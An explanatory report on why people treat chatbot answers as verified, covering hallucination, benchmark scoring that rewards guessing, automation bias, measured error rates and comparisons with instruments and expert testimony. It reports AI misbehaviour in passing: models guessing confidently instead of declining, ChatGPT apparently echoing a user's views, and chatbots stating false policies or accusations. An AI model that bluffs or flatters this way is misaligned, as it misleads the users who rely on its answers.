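# Treating AI Answers as Authoritative: Why People Trust Unverified Model Output and How to Check It

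## What does it mean to treat an AI answer as authoritative?

Treating an AI answer as authoritative means acting on it or repeating it as if someone had already verified it. The answers this report covers come from language models, systems that developers train on large amounts of text and that produce replies word by word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use these models, as do the AI summaries at the top of many search results.

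In April 2026 the researcher Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a paper that Illingworth had written with Kirsten Jack. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth and Jack had not studied memory, and the figure appears nowhere in their text. They had run poetry workshops on environmental change with a Manchester group that supports people living with mental health needs and a Bristol group that works with asylum seekers and refugees, then analysed the poems to learn what the participants knew and thought. The summary also dated the paper to 2019 instead of 2018. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) recounts spotting the error only because of having written the paper. The summary had the confident tone of an abstract, and a number like 27% "makes a sentence feel checked".

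Researchers call a false statement that a model produces and presents as fact a hallucination. A stranger to the paper who believed the 27% would have made a separate mistake, one of inference:

1. This answer is fluent, specific and confident.
2. Someone who writes that way about a subject has usually studied it or looked it up.
3. So someone has checked this answer against the world.

Judging people's knowledge by whether they sound like experts works fairly well. A person who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics, because it is hard to pick up the language of a field without picking up some of its content. The philosopher P.D. Magnus calls this an appeal to plausibility of style and argues in *On trusting chatbots* (2025) that it fails for language models. A model learns from text how experts sound and can reproduce that style whether or not the content is right. From a human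 author, a precise figure such as "27%" suggests that somebody measured something, but it loses that value in a model's answer because the model can generate "27%" as easily as "somewhat".

A claim's content gives only a little more protection. Magnus once asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, an idea from the philosophy of science, and it credited the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader can tell from the thesis's name that this is wrong. The claim about poetry has no such visible flaw, since it is quite believable that verse helps people remember things. Magnus concludes that a reader can use plausibility to reject an absurd answer but not to accept a sensible-looking one, because a model does not reliably mark which of its sentences are conjecture.

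Magnus also makes a stronger and more doubtful claim, that a chatbot has a model of discourse but none of the world, and so cannot be concerned with truth at all. Magnus discusses a counterexample, a small model trained on transcripts of the board game Othello that turned out to hold an internal representation of the board, but sets it aside because its training text contained only games. Magnus's own tests used ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, and models have improved enormously since. But even if the stronger claim is false, it is a mistake to infer from an answer's tone that it has been checked. If a model is right nineteen times in twenty, a reader who makes this inference will accept the wrong answer as readily as the other nineteen. The reasoning is bad even when the answer is true, because the reader is then right only by luck.

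### How a model produces an answer

Developers first train a model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. When a user asks a question, the model generates a likely next word based on the conversation so far, adds it to the reply, and repeats until the reply is complete. Without web search, it does not look anything up. If a fact appears thousands of times in the training text, the likely continuation is usually true. If the fact appears once or never, the model may still have learned what an answer of that type looks like.

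OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of their colleague Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different answers, all wrong. They then asked for his birthday and got three different dates, also all wrong (OpenAI, *Why language models hallucinate*). *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) traces such errors to two stages of a model's development. The first is next-word training, which creates a statistical pressure towards them. An earlier version of the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), explains that if nothing in the training text separates the true statements of some type from the false ones, a model that generates statements of that type will get some of them wrong.

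The other stage is testing. Most tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, while declining to answer earns zero. Even guessing a stranger's birthday, which is right about once in 365 tries, scores better on average than "I don't know". Developers who optimise for such tests end up with models that guess when they are unsure.

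The confidence and fluency that readers take as signs that an answer was checked come partly from how models are trained. Many developers refine their models with ratings from human judges, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how those judges often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Training then rewards the model for sounding sure, regardless of how strong its evidence is.

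On the whole, web search improves the process. The system turns the question into search queries, fetches pages, and gives their text to the model, which uses it to write a reply with links. Illingworth reports now getting almost no invented references, which were once common. The remaining problem is overclaiming, where the summary of a real source goes further than the source does, for instance by turning a correlation into a cause.

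That is possible because the model still composes the reply word by word. The fetched page may be wrong, the reply may depart from it, or a link may lead to a page that does not contain the claim. The AI company Oumi checked for the last problem in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the linked pages did not fully support 37% of the correct answers when Google used its Gemini 2 model. With Gemini 3, the overviews became more accurate, but that share rose to 56%. The percentages are estimates because Oumi used AI judges, including one of its own products, and corrected for their errors with a hand-checked sample.

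*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) cites a much lower figure from a 2026 study by Xu and colleagues, which found that about 11% of 98,020 claims lacked sufficient support. The two results are easier to reconcile than they look, because this one counts claims and the other counts whole answers. If each claim in an answer had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, an answer with seven claims would contain at least one unsupported claim 56% of the time. The match with the other result is a coincidence, since the studies covered different systems, but the calculation shows how a modest rate of unsupported claims can leave most answers with at least one.

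Links therefore give readers a new reason to make the faulty inference. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citation failures, cites earlier experiments in which readers found an answer more credible when it had more citations, whether or not the citations supported it. A row of links shows that the system retrieved some pages, though it looks like evidence that the answer was checked. Readers still have to open the pages to learn what they contain.

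Encyclopedia entries and newspaper articles can be wrong, but an editor has usually seen them before readers do. Tanise Pagnan Ceron, a research fellow at Bocconi University, argues against equating them with chatbot answers, because each answer is newly generated when a user asks, can differ from the last answer to the same question, and has not been seen by a reviewer or editor. The same is true of AI search summaries. The Miami Herald reported that two identical Google queries made seconds apart may produce one accurate overview and one inaccurate one.

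### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Many people now use generative AI to get information. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 38% of people surveyed in nine countries for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* had done so in the past week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. Others see AI answers without asking for them. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) describes an August 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 77% of US adults said they see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, and 59% said they see them often or extremely often.

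Simon's survey also shows why it helps to distinguish trust from reliance. *Trust* is an attitude towards a source, while *reliance* is the behaviour of acting on an answer or adopting it. Among people who used AI to answer factual questions, 75% said they trusted the answers. But when Simon and colleagues asked why people use AI, 64% chose speed and ease, and only 21% said that it gives them more reliable information than other sources. Someone can rely on a chatbot every day because it is quick, without having considered how often it is right. A survey question about trust is therefore a poor guide to what people do with a particular answer.

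Reliance as such is no fault. If an answer is correct, adopting it is the right thing to do. *Overreliance* means adopting answers that are wrong and that the person could have rejected or checked. The last condition matters, because a person who had no means of finding out has made no error of judgement. A stranger reading about the 27% did have the means, since the paper was there to open. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones, and the way to measure it is to subtract one acceptance rate from the other. Take three imaginary readers who each receive 100 answers, 80 of them correct:

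| Reader | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 (100%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 points |
| Accepts four in five, at random | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 0 points |
| Looks into the doubtful ones | 72 of 80 (90%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 70 points |

The reader who picks at random accepts 80 answers, as many as are correct, but cannot tell good answers from bad. The careful reader accepts 76, with a quarter as many errors. *AI as Part of Self*, a position paper by Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), describes a decision-theoretic version of this distinction. It separates *reliance loss*, which comes from deferring to the AI too often or too rarely, from *discrimination loss*, which comes from deferring in the wrong cases. General advice to be more sceptical can only address reliance loss. A reader who follows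 it by rejecting answers at random will reject true and false ones alike.

*Automation bias*, the oldest of these terms, is the tendency to follow an automated aid even against other available evidence. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka established the term in the 1990s with experiments in which professional pilots in a cockpit simulator, and students on a simulated flight task, used automated aids that monitored the flight and recommended actions. Researchers who study it distinguish errors of commission, in which an operator carries out a wrong recommendation although other instruments contradict it, from errors of omission, in which an operator misses a problem because the aid raised no alarm. Chatbot users can make both kinds of error. They may repeat a false figure, or overlook a drug interaction because the answer left it out.

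The comparison is limited because a pilot who ignores contrary evidence has it in view on the other instruments. Someone reading a chatbot's reply often has nothing else on the screen and has to look for any contrary evidence.

### Names for the mistake

Some people use the term "oracle fallacy" for assuming that an answer has been checked because it sounds confident, though this is not an established technical term. The name refers to the oracle at Delphi, whose priestess spoke for Apollo. In *There is no oracle*, Henderson recalls that Socrates was troubled when the oracle declared nobody wiser than him, and began asking what the verdict could mean.

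The neurologist Steven Novella, writing for Science-Based Medicine, uses the phrase "oracle problem" for people who consult chatbots as if they were an unassailable source of definitive information. His example is Dana Ullman, an advocate of homeopathy, who offered published conversations with ChatGPT as evidence and challenged Novella to debate the chatbot. Novella instead asked ChatGPT whether any homeopathic treatment works better than placebo. It replied that no remedy has convincing, reproducible evidence for any condition. Because models tend to agree with their users, Novella suspects that Ullman's prompts led ChatGPT to repeat Ullman's own views. If so, the conversations were not fully independent evidence for those views.

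Gutoreva and colleagues use "oracle" to describe a change in how people look things up. A search engine returns a list of sources for the user to compare, whereas a chatbot searches, weighs and summarizes in one step and returns a single text. The user may then feel well informed while losing sight of what went into the answer. Their argument is conceptual, and they present no data of their own. The word also has technical uses. In AI safety research, an "oracle" is an AI system that only answers questions, and for software testers, a "test oracle" is whatever they use to determine whether a program's output is correct.

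A newer, related term is *cognitive surrender*, which the researchers Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave use to mean adopting an AI answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition or reasoning. The term describes a behavior, and possible reasons for it include the faulty inference, hurry and indifference.

Treating an AI answer as authoritative is different from the "LLM fallacy" (LLM stands for large language model), which *The LLM Fallacy* (Kim, Yu and Yi, 2026) defines as mistaking work done with a model's help for evidence of one's own competence. Its examples include people who produce working software they could not repair, or fluent text in a language they have not mastered. People can make this error whether or not the output is correct. A programmer can test every line a model wrote and still overestimate their own skill, while someone who judges their own skill accurately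 may believe a model's unverified claim that poetry boosts memory by 27%.

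## How often are AI answers wrong, and do the wrong ones look different?

How often AI answers are wrong depends on the question and on whether the model can search the web. The same model can be nearly perfect on well-known facts and unreliable on obscure ones. A useful test has to count wrong answers separately from responses like "I don't know", because those responses only waste a little of the user's time, while a wrong answer may go unnoticed.

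### Hard questions without web search

AA-Omniscience, a test run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, does count them separately. The first version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Each question has one short, exact answer, such as a name, a date or a number. One asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. Another asks which Privy Council case of 2020 dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law. The model has to answer from memory, with no web search or documents. It is told to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than answering wrongly.

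The AA-Omniscience questions are deliberately hard. An automated system wrote them from authoritative sources to cover facts that only an expert in the field would know, and the company tested them on leading models to make sure they were difficult enough. Someone who asks a chatbot everyday questions should therefore expect a much lower error rate than the test's. The test is more useful for comparing models and for seeing how they respond at the limits of their knowledge.

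A separate model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Two scores follow from these counts:

- **Net score** = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions
- **Hallucination rate** = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. The hallucination rate measures how often, among the questions a model did not get right, it gave a wrong answer when it could have declined. People can easily misread this rate as the chance that an answer is wrong.

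The current leader shows how far apart the two can be. On the leaderboard for the test's latest version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has 79% correct and a net score of 67. For every 100 questions, that implies:

1. 79 − 67 = 12 wrong answers.
2. 100 − 79 − 12 = 9 questions that it declined or answered only in part.
3. A hallucination rate of 12 ÷ (12 + 9), or about 57%.
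4. A share of wrong answers among its definite answers, meaning those that were simply right or wrong, of 12 ÷ (79 + 12), or about 13%.

About one in eight of Fable 5.2's definite answers is false, on questions that most people could not answer. Its 57% hallucination rate might suggest that most of what it says is false, but that rate covers only the 21 questions it did not answer correctly. It answered 12 of them wrongly and declined the other nine. The rate is high because the model seldom declines, and it can even rise as a model learns. If Fable 5.2 learned one of the nine answers it now declines to give, its hallucination rate would rise to 12 ÷ 20, or 60%, although it would make no more errors than before.

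Google's Gemini 4 Argon behaves very differently. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports the model's results on the first version of the test alongside those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The table below adds two older models from the paper by Jackson and colleagues. The shares of wrong and declined answers are calculated from the published figures using the same arithmetic.

| Model | Version of the test | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong among definite answers |
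|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | First | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 58% |
| GPT-5 (high) | First | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra | First | 63% | 19% | 18% | 51% | 23% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | First | 50% | 7.5% | 42.5% | 15% | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 13% |

Argon answers fewer questions correctly than GPT-6 Astra, but its answers are safer to rely on without checking. About one in eight of Argon's definite answers is wrong, compared with almost one in four of Astra's. However, Argon leaves more than twice as many questions without a full answer. Out of 100 questions, Astra gets 13 more right and 11 or 12 more wrong. Their net scores are almost the same, 43 for Astra and 42 for Argon, because the scoring assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. A user who acts on the answers without checking them may lose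 far more from one wrong deadline than they gain from one extra fact, and would do better with Argon.

On the current version of the test, Argon's hallucination rate is 4%. The rate applies only to questions that Argon did not get right, so Argon can have answered at most 4 questions in 100 wrongly, compared with 12 for Fable 5.2. Argon's definite answers would be as likely to be wrong as Fable's only if Argon got no more than about a fifth of the questions right. That is very unlikely, because Argon got half of them right on the first version, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that net scores fell by only about two points on average when it revised the questions.

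A low hallucination rate does not by itself make a model's answers reliable. In 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku declined or only partially answered most questions, and its hallucination rate was 26%, far below GPT-5's 81%. But it answered so few questions correctly that 58% of its definite answers were wrong, a slightly higher share than GPT-5's. To judge how far to trust an answer, a user needs to know both the share of questions the model answers correctly and its hallucination rate.

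Models have improved quickly on this test. In the first results, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, which is what a model would get by declining every question. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Fable 5.2 scored 67 on a version without the questions that had become too easy, so the improvement is probably larger than the difference in scores.

### Why models still guess

Even the leading model, when it fails to answer a question correctly, gives a wrong answer more than half the time instead of declining, although it was told to decline when unsure. One reason is the scoring that Kalai and colleagues describe, in which a guess can gain points but never lose any.

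The penalty for a wrong answer determines how confident a model should be before it answers. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, declining earns zero and a wrong answer loses *w* points. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *w*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *w* ÷ (1 + *w*). With no penalty, any guess is worth making. With a penalty of one point, as in AA-Omniscience, a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of nine points it should answer only above 90%. So even a model perfectly tuned to the AA-Omniscience net score would give some answers that are barely more likely to be right than wrong.

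Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers should change the scoring of mainstream tests, because a few specialised hallucination tests could not outweigh all the others that reward guessing. That has happened in part. Artificial Analysis now includes AA-Omniscience in its Intelligence Index, a widely cited ranking that combines nine tests. Correct answers count for 10% of the index and avoiding hallucinations for 5%. The company's newer Artificial Analysis Decision Index uses a multiple-choice version of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and gives the model an option to decline.

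Most of the main index still gives models no credit for withholding an answer they have reason to doubt. In FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test that makes up 15% of the index, an attempt that fails any essential check scores zero, so submitting doubtful code scores no worse than submitting nothing. That may be reasonable for code, which the user can run, but it does little to discourage models from guessing in general.

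Some developers have nevertheless produced models that guess much less. On the first version of AA-Omniscience, the hallucination rate was 81% for GPT-5 in 2025, and in September 2026 it was 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 15% for Argon. These figures do not prove that the new scoring caused the change, but they show that a capable model does not have to guess often, and that developers differ in how much guessing they accept. Argon got 5 percentage points fewer questions right than an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but still came close to the top in net score because it made so few errors.

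### The same question asked again

A model can give both correct and incorrect answers to the same question if asked more than once. It usually picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates, so its answers vary, and a score from a single try does not measure how much they vary.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI models are wrong on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 groups of four, each made up of an original question and three close variants with changes to names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times, without search or other tools.

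The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. A stricter standard required a model to answer all four variants in a group correctly on each of four tries, for 16 correct answers in all. The same five models met that standard for an average of 86% of the groups, and the best of them for 92%.

If a model that is right 97% of the time made its errors at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time (0.97^16). The models did much better than that, so their errors are concentrated in a minority of groups where they fail repeatedly. Asking once is as good as asking 16 times for most easy questions, but there are a few on which the model is unreliable however often you ask, and you can't tell which ones from its overall score.

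To find weak spots, the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it in at least one of four tries, so the test overstates how often models get easy questions wrong in general. Human raters working with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad got 91% of the original questions right, even after the researchers had removed those that fewer than three of four raters could solve. Questions about what is in an image accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, so someone who asks a chatbot to read a chart or count objects in a photograph has more reason for doubt than someone who asks an equally simple question in words.

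Repeating a question can reveal an error if the answer changes, but a model may be wrong every time. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests how well AI systems detect changes on land from four decades of satellite images, and reports how often each model reached the right conclusion when it worked through 226 questions three times. Claude Opus 5.5 was right all three times on 193 questions, right once or twice on 13, and wrong every time on 20. Across the six leading models, 110 cases had mixed results, and in 156 the model was wrong all three times. The three wrong answers in those 156 cases may have differed from each other. But a user who repeats a question and gets the same answer has not ruled out an error, because the model may be wrong for the same reason each time.

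*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a study by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, tested how consistent leading chatbots are on questions the public needs answered. Staff asked the chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They scored repeated answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They assessed factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, whether the information was current, consistency over time, and balance on civic matters.

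Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods that circulate about the more sensitive topics. The recurring problem was outdated information, such as an old figure or policy presented as current. Several chatbots also gave a single answer for the whole United Kingdom on matters where England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules. Clear inconsistency was rarer. In one of the handful of cases, a model that had been answering coherently stopped doing so altogether.

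Full Fact asked only 22 questions, too few to establish an error rate for chatbots in general. The results are still useful because the same people checked the same answers repeatedly against a benchmark they had researched themselves. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British research organisation, reached a similar conclusion with CitizenQuery-UK, its test of questions about public services. ODI found that the quality of answers varied widely in every model it tested, with a long tail of poor ones. When the researchers included examples of good answers in the prompt, a common way to improve a model's output, the models wrote less and became less accurate.

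### Answers with web search

A model with web search doesn't rely only on its training. That should help most with obscure facts and recent changes, where the tests above found many errors. The available measurements suggest that search-based answers to factual questions are mostly right.

Oumi estimates that Google's AI Overviews are correct about nine times in ten. With Gemini 3, the links did not fully support 56% of the correct answers, so only about four overviews in ten were both correct and fully supported by their links. An answer without full support may still be correct, since the fact may come from the model's training or from a page other than the one linked. But a reader who wants to confirm it will have to look beyond the links. The risk of incomplete support is lower for a single claim, at about 11% in the study by Xu and colleagues.

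AI answers about news are wrong more often. TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* describes an October 2025 study in which the BBC and 22 other public media organisations, from 18 countries in all, gave chatbots access to their content and asked about specific stories. About 45% of the answers contained errors. That is several times the error rate of Google's overviews, probably in part because an answer about a news story contains many separate claims, any of which can be wrong. The models tested are also more than a year old, and the study found that chatbots were improving.

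Chatbots can also misread the news coverage they work from. The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact checking in BBC news study* mentions that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, working from court coverage, accused a journalist of the crimes he had reported on. The article is mainly about an earlier BBC study of AI assistants, which The Decoder notes lacked independent reviewers and a comparison with how often people make similar mistakes when they summarise the news. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much worse chatbots' summaries are than people's.

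Search can fail because the right page is missing from the results. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that neither web search nor extra reasoning was enough to make models reliable at judging whether claims were true. The researchers then built a database of summaries of articles by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, and gave the model the most relevant ones with each claim. The best score rose from 0.27 to 0.90, where 1 means the model sorted every claim into the right category. They concluded that the main obstacle was getting the right information, more than reasoning about it.

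The size of that gain should be treated with some caution, because a summary of a fact-check usually includes the verdict. The models had to find and apply an existing answer, which is much easier than checking a claim from scratch. On the open web, such an answer may not exist yet, or the model may not use it. In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims then circulating online. Multiple models repeated misinformation, both before and after Full Fact published its corrections. In the charity's ten-week test, by contrast, no chatbot repeated the core misinformation. The age of the claims may explain the difference, since journalists have covered voter ID and asylum support for years, while a new fake image may spread widely before anyone has examined it.

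### Can a reader recognise a wrong answer?

These tests graded answers on their content and did not ask readers to identify wrong answers by their style. The evidence on wording, detail and tone is therefore indirect, but most of it suggests that these features do not reliably show whether an answer is wrong.

Jackson and colleagues give sample answers to the question about coal coke. The correct one is "24.8", and the incorrect one is "28.0 million Btu per short ton". If anything, the wrong answer looks more professional because it includes the unit. The example shows why precision is weak evidence that an answer is correct, but it is only an illustration of the grading rules and does not show how often wrong answers look better than right ones.

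More detail can make an error more likely, because each added claim is another chance to be wrong. Some of the most consequential errors in Full Fact's test were omissions. A reply that gives the English rule as if it applied everywhere seems complete, and a reader in Scotland would notice the gap only if they already knew that the rules differ. An outdated benefit rate is similarly hard to spot, because last year's figure looks just like this year's.

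Readers can recognize some wrong answers because they contradict themselves or become incoherent, like the one Full Fact recorded. A warning that a value is uncertain without checking a reliable source is also worth taking seriously. How much a reader can infer from the absence of such a warning depends on the model, and can be roughly estimated from the AA-Omniscience figures. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly, and 44% of its definite answers were right, so getting a definite answer was almost no evidence that it was correct. For Argon, the corresponding figures are 50% and 87%, so getting a definite answer is real evidence that it is correct. A confident tone adds little to that, since most users have no record of how often each model's confident answers turn out to be wrong.

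A user can often judge the risk of error better from the question than from the answer. In these tests, models were weakest on questions about obscure figures, rules that had changed recently or vary by region, news that broke that morning, and the contents of pictures. A user can recognize such questions before reading the reply.

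## How is trusting a model different from trusting a tool with a known error rate?

People rely on instruments every day without checking them. A parent who reads 39 °C on a thermometer does not look for a second thermometer, and an accountant does not redo a calculator's sums by hand. Someone has tested instruments of that type for these uses, so neither person is assuming that an answer was checked because it looks confident.

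### What makes it reasonable to trust an instrument

Thermometers are a good example because their makers work to detailed standards. ASTM's *Standard Specification for Mercury-in-Glass, Maximum Self-Registering Clinical Thermometers* sets requirements for scale, stability and accuracy, and gives methods for testing them. The 1981 version allowed an error of 0.2 °C for readings between 35.8 and 37.0 °C, and 0.3 °C below that. According to NIST, the US standards agency, a related standard covers mercury thermometers from −80 to 405 °C, and these can go a relatively long time between recalibrations. When a thermometer fails, the user can often tell, because the glass cracks, the mercury separates, or the reading is implausible for a child who is running around.

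The parent therefore relies on five things, probably without knowing it: a measured error, a stated range of use, stable behaviour, a way to recalibrate, and failures that usually show. A calculator meets most of these conditions more simply. It follows a fixed procedure, so the same keys give the same result, and it displays an error if the user divides by zero.

An instrument does not have to be nearly perfect to deserve this kind of trust. Laboratory tests are wrong far more often than calculators, and doctors can still use them well if they know the rates. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it comes back positive for 90% of people who have a disease. Its specificity is 95%, meaning that it comes back negative for 95% of people who don't have it. If 2% of the people tested have the disease (its prevalence), 1,000 tests give these results on average:

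| Result | Have the disease | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Negative | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

A positive result is right only 18 times in 67, or 27% of the time, because there are so many healthy people that even a 5% error rate among them produces more positives than the disease does. A negative result is right 99.8% of the time. A doctor who knows this can reassure the people with negative results and order a second test for the others. The general formula for the share of positive results that are right is:

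(sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If the doctor gives the same test only to people with symptoms, and 20% of them have the disease, the chance that a positive result is correct rises to 82%. The doctor can work out how far to trust a positive result in this group.

Overall, the test in the table is right for 949 people out of 1,000. Someone told only that it is "95% accurate" would badly overestimate how likely a positive result is to be correct.

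### Which of these conditions does a language model meet?

Language models have measured error rates too. On the hard questions of AA-Omniscience, about 13% of Claude Fable 5.2's definite answers are wrong. But a tenant who asks it how much notice a landlord in Glasgow must give cannot conclude that the reply has a 13% chance of being wrong. The question belongs to many groups, such as legal questions, questions about Scotland, and questions about rules that may have changed recently. The model may have a different error rate for each group, and nobody has measured most of them.

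The probability we assign to a single case depends on which group of cases we compare it with. Philosophers of probability call this the reference-class problem. A model that gets 99% of common questions right and 60% of obscure ones will score about 95% on a test in which nine-tenths of the questions are common. But someone who asks it only obscure questions will get wrong answers 40% of the time.

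The medical test has the same problem, since its value depends on who takes it. But doctors know which groups matter and often have an estimate of how common the disease is in each. It is much harder to tell which questions are easy or hard for a model.

Trusting a model is different partly because its ability is uneven across tasks that look alike to people. A thermometer that is accurate at 37 °C and 39 °C will almost certainly be accurate at 38 °C. A model's success on similar questions is weaker evidence that it will get the next one right. In Kelly and colleagues' test of easy questions, even the best models sometimes got a question right and then failed on a close variant or a repeat of it.

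A model also has no scale showing where its range ends. A user can type in any question, and unless the model declines, an answer outside its reliable range looks like any other. A model that often declines when it doesn't know, such as Gemini 4 Argon, comes closer to having a visible limit.

In the *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York court case over the management of a trust, an expert witness used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to cross-check a calculation of damages. He could not remember his prompt or say what sources Copilot had used or how it worked. When the court ran a single prompt in Copilot repeatedly, the answer was different each time. The court also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for use in court, and the reply recommended having experts verify them. The court decided that it had no evidence of Copilot's reliability, either in general or for this calculation,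 and did not trust the expert's figures. An account of the case by the lawyers Barrington Dyer, Jacob Karim and Curtis Park is reprinted in the May meeting agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the evidence rules of US federal courts.

Developers can remove much of the randomness, which makes a model's answers more repeatable but not more accurate. They also replace the models behind their products, sometimes without telling users, so an error rate measured in spring may no longer apply in autumn. Companies that build software on a model can often choose a fixed version, but usually only until the developer retires it.

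A laboratory can recalibrate a thermometer by comparing it with a reference and correcting for the difference. If the thermometer always reads 0.3 °C too high, the laboratory can subtract 0.3 from each reading. The closest equivalent for a model is to run it again on questions with known answers. This can reveal that the error rate has changed, for example that the model now gets about 5% of tenancy questions wrong, but it does not give the user a correction to apply to the next answer.

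A model's failures are often hard to notice. A broken thermometer may show nothing, while a model that lacks a fact can still write a complete, plausible sentence about it.

### Can a model be trusted like an expert?

Unlike a thermometer, which gives a number, a chatbot answers in sentences, as a person would. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) argues that users may therefore treat its answers as something like testimony, philosophers' term for learning something from another person's word. According to *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), people already do this selectively, accepting a model's statements about facts as testimony but dismissing those about its own inner states.

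Everyone relies on the testimony of scientists, journalists and other experts because nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, as Google researchers Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. A patient doesn't know a doctor's exact error rate either, and relies instead on the doctor's credentials, track record and accountability.

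Models can earn something like credentials by passing professional exams. When a person passes a medical exam, that is evidence they could also answer questions that weren't on it, because someone who has learned enough medicine to pass has usually learned much of the rest. A pass is weaker evidence for a model, because its abilities are less even and its training may have included very similar questions.

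A model's track record is hard to use. The model may have answered millions of legal questions, but no one has checked how most of those answers turned out. A solicitor's clients and colleagues see at least some of the results of the solicitor's advice, and their next piece of advice comes from the same person. If a developer replaces a model, the only track record available at first is that of earlier models.

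A model can't be held accountable like a doctor, who can lose a licence for reckless advice. It has no licence or income to lose, although the company that offers it does. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after flying. A Canadian tribunal later ordered the airline to compensate him. The ruling gives companies a reason to check what their chatbots tell customers about their own products. Someone who follows a general-purpose chatbot's advice in a private decision usually has much less recourse.

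An expert can also explain a conclusion when asked, and cross-examination relies on this. A model can give reasons too, often good ones, but it generates them the same way it generates the answer, and they may not describe how it reached it. The reasons are still useful if the user can check them independently.

Philosophers disagree about whether a model can give testimony. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a model can neither deserve trust nor fail to deserve it, because it has no internal means of forming, holding or revising beliefs. The paper calls the resulting condition, in which plausible language takes the place of evaluating a claim, "epistemia". Marchal and colleagues acknowledge the dispute but think it can be set aside for practical purposes. They adopt reliabilism, the view that a system's outputs can be justified if it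 tracks the truth reliably, whether or not it understands anything.

The reliabilist view is more useful for deciding whether to act on an answer. It would be odd to distrust a thermometer because it has no beliefs, so a lack of beliefs cannot by itself make it a mistake to rely on a model. It would rule out trusting a model the way one trusts a sincere person who would be ashamed to mislead. If a model cannot be trusted in that way, relying on it requires the same evidence as relying on an instrument: how often it is right and under what conditions.

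Even a low average error rate may not be enough to make a model trustworthy. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* draws on the philosopher Edward Craig's account of a good informant, who must be competent and also give some sign that the person asking can use to decide whether to rely on them. A doctor who says "I'd want a specialist to look at this" gives such a sign. A model that is right 95% of the time but equally confident in every answer is competent in Craig's sense but not a good informant. Marchal and colleagues similarly want AI systems to show more than competence, including claims that others can test.

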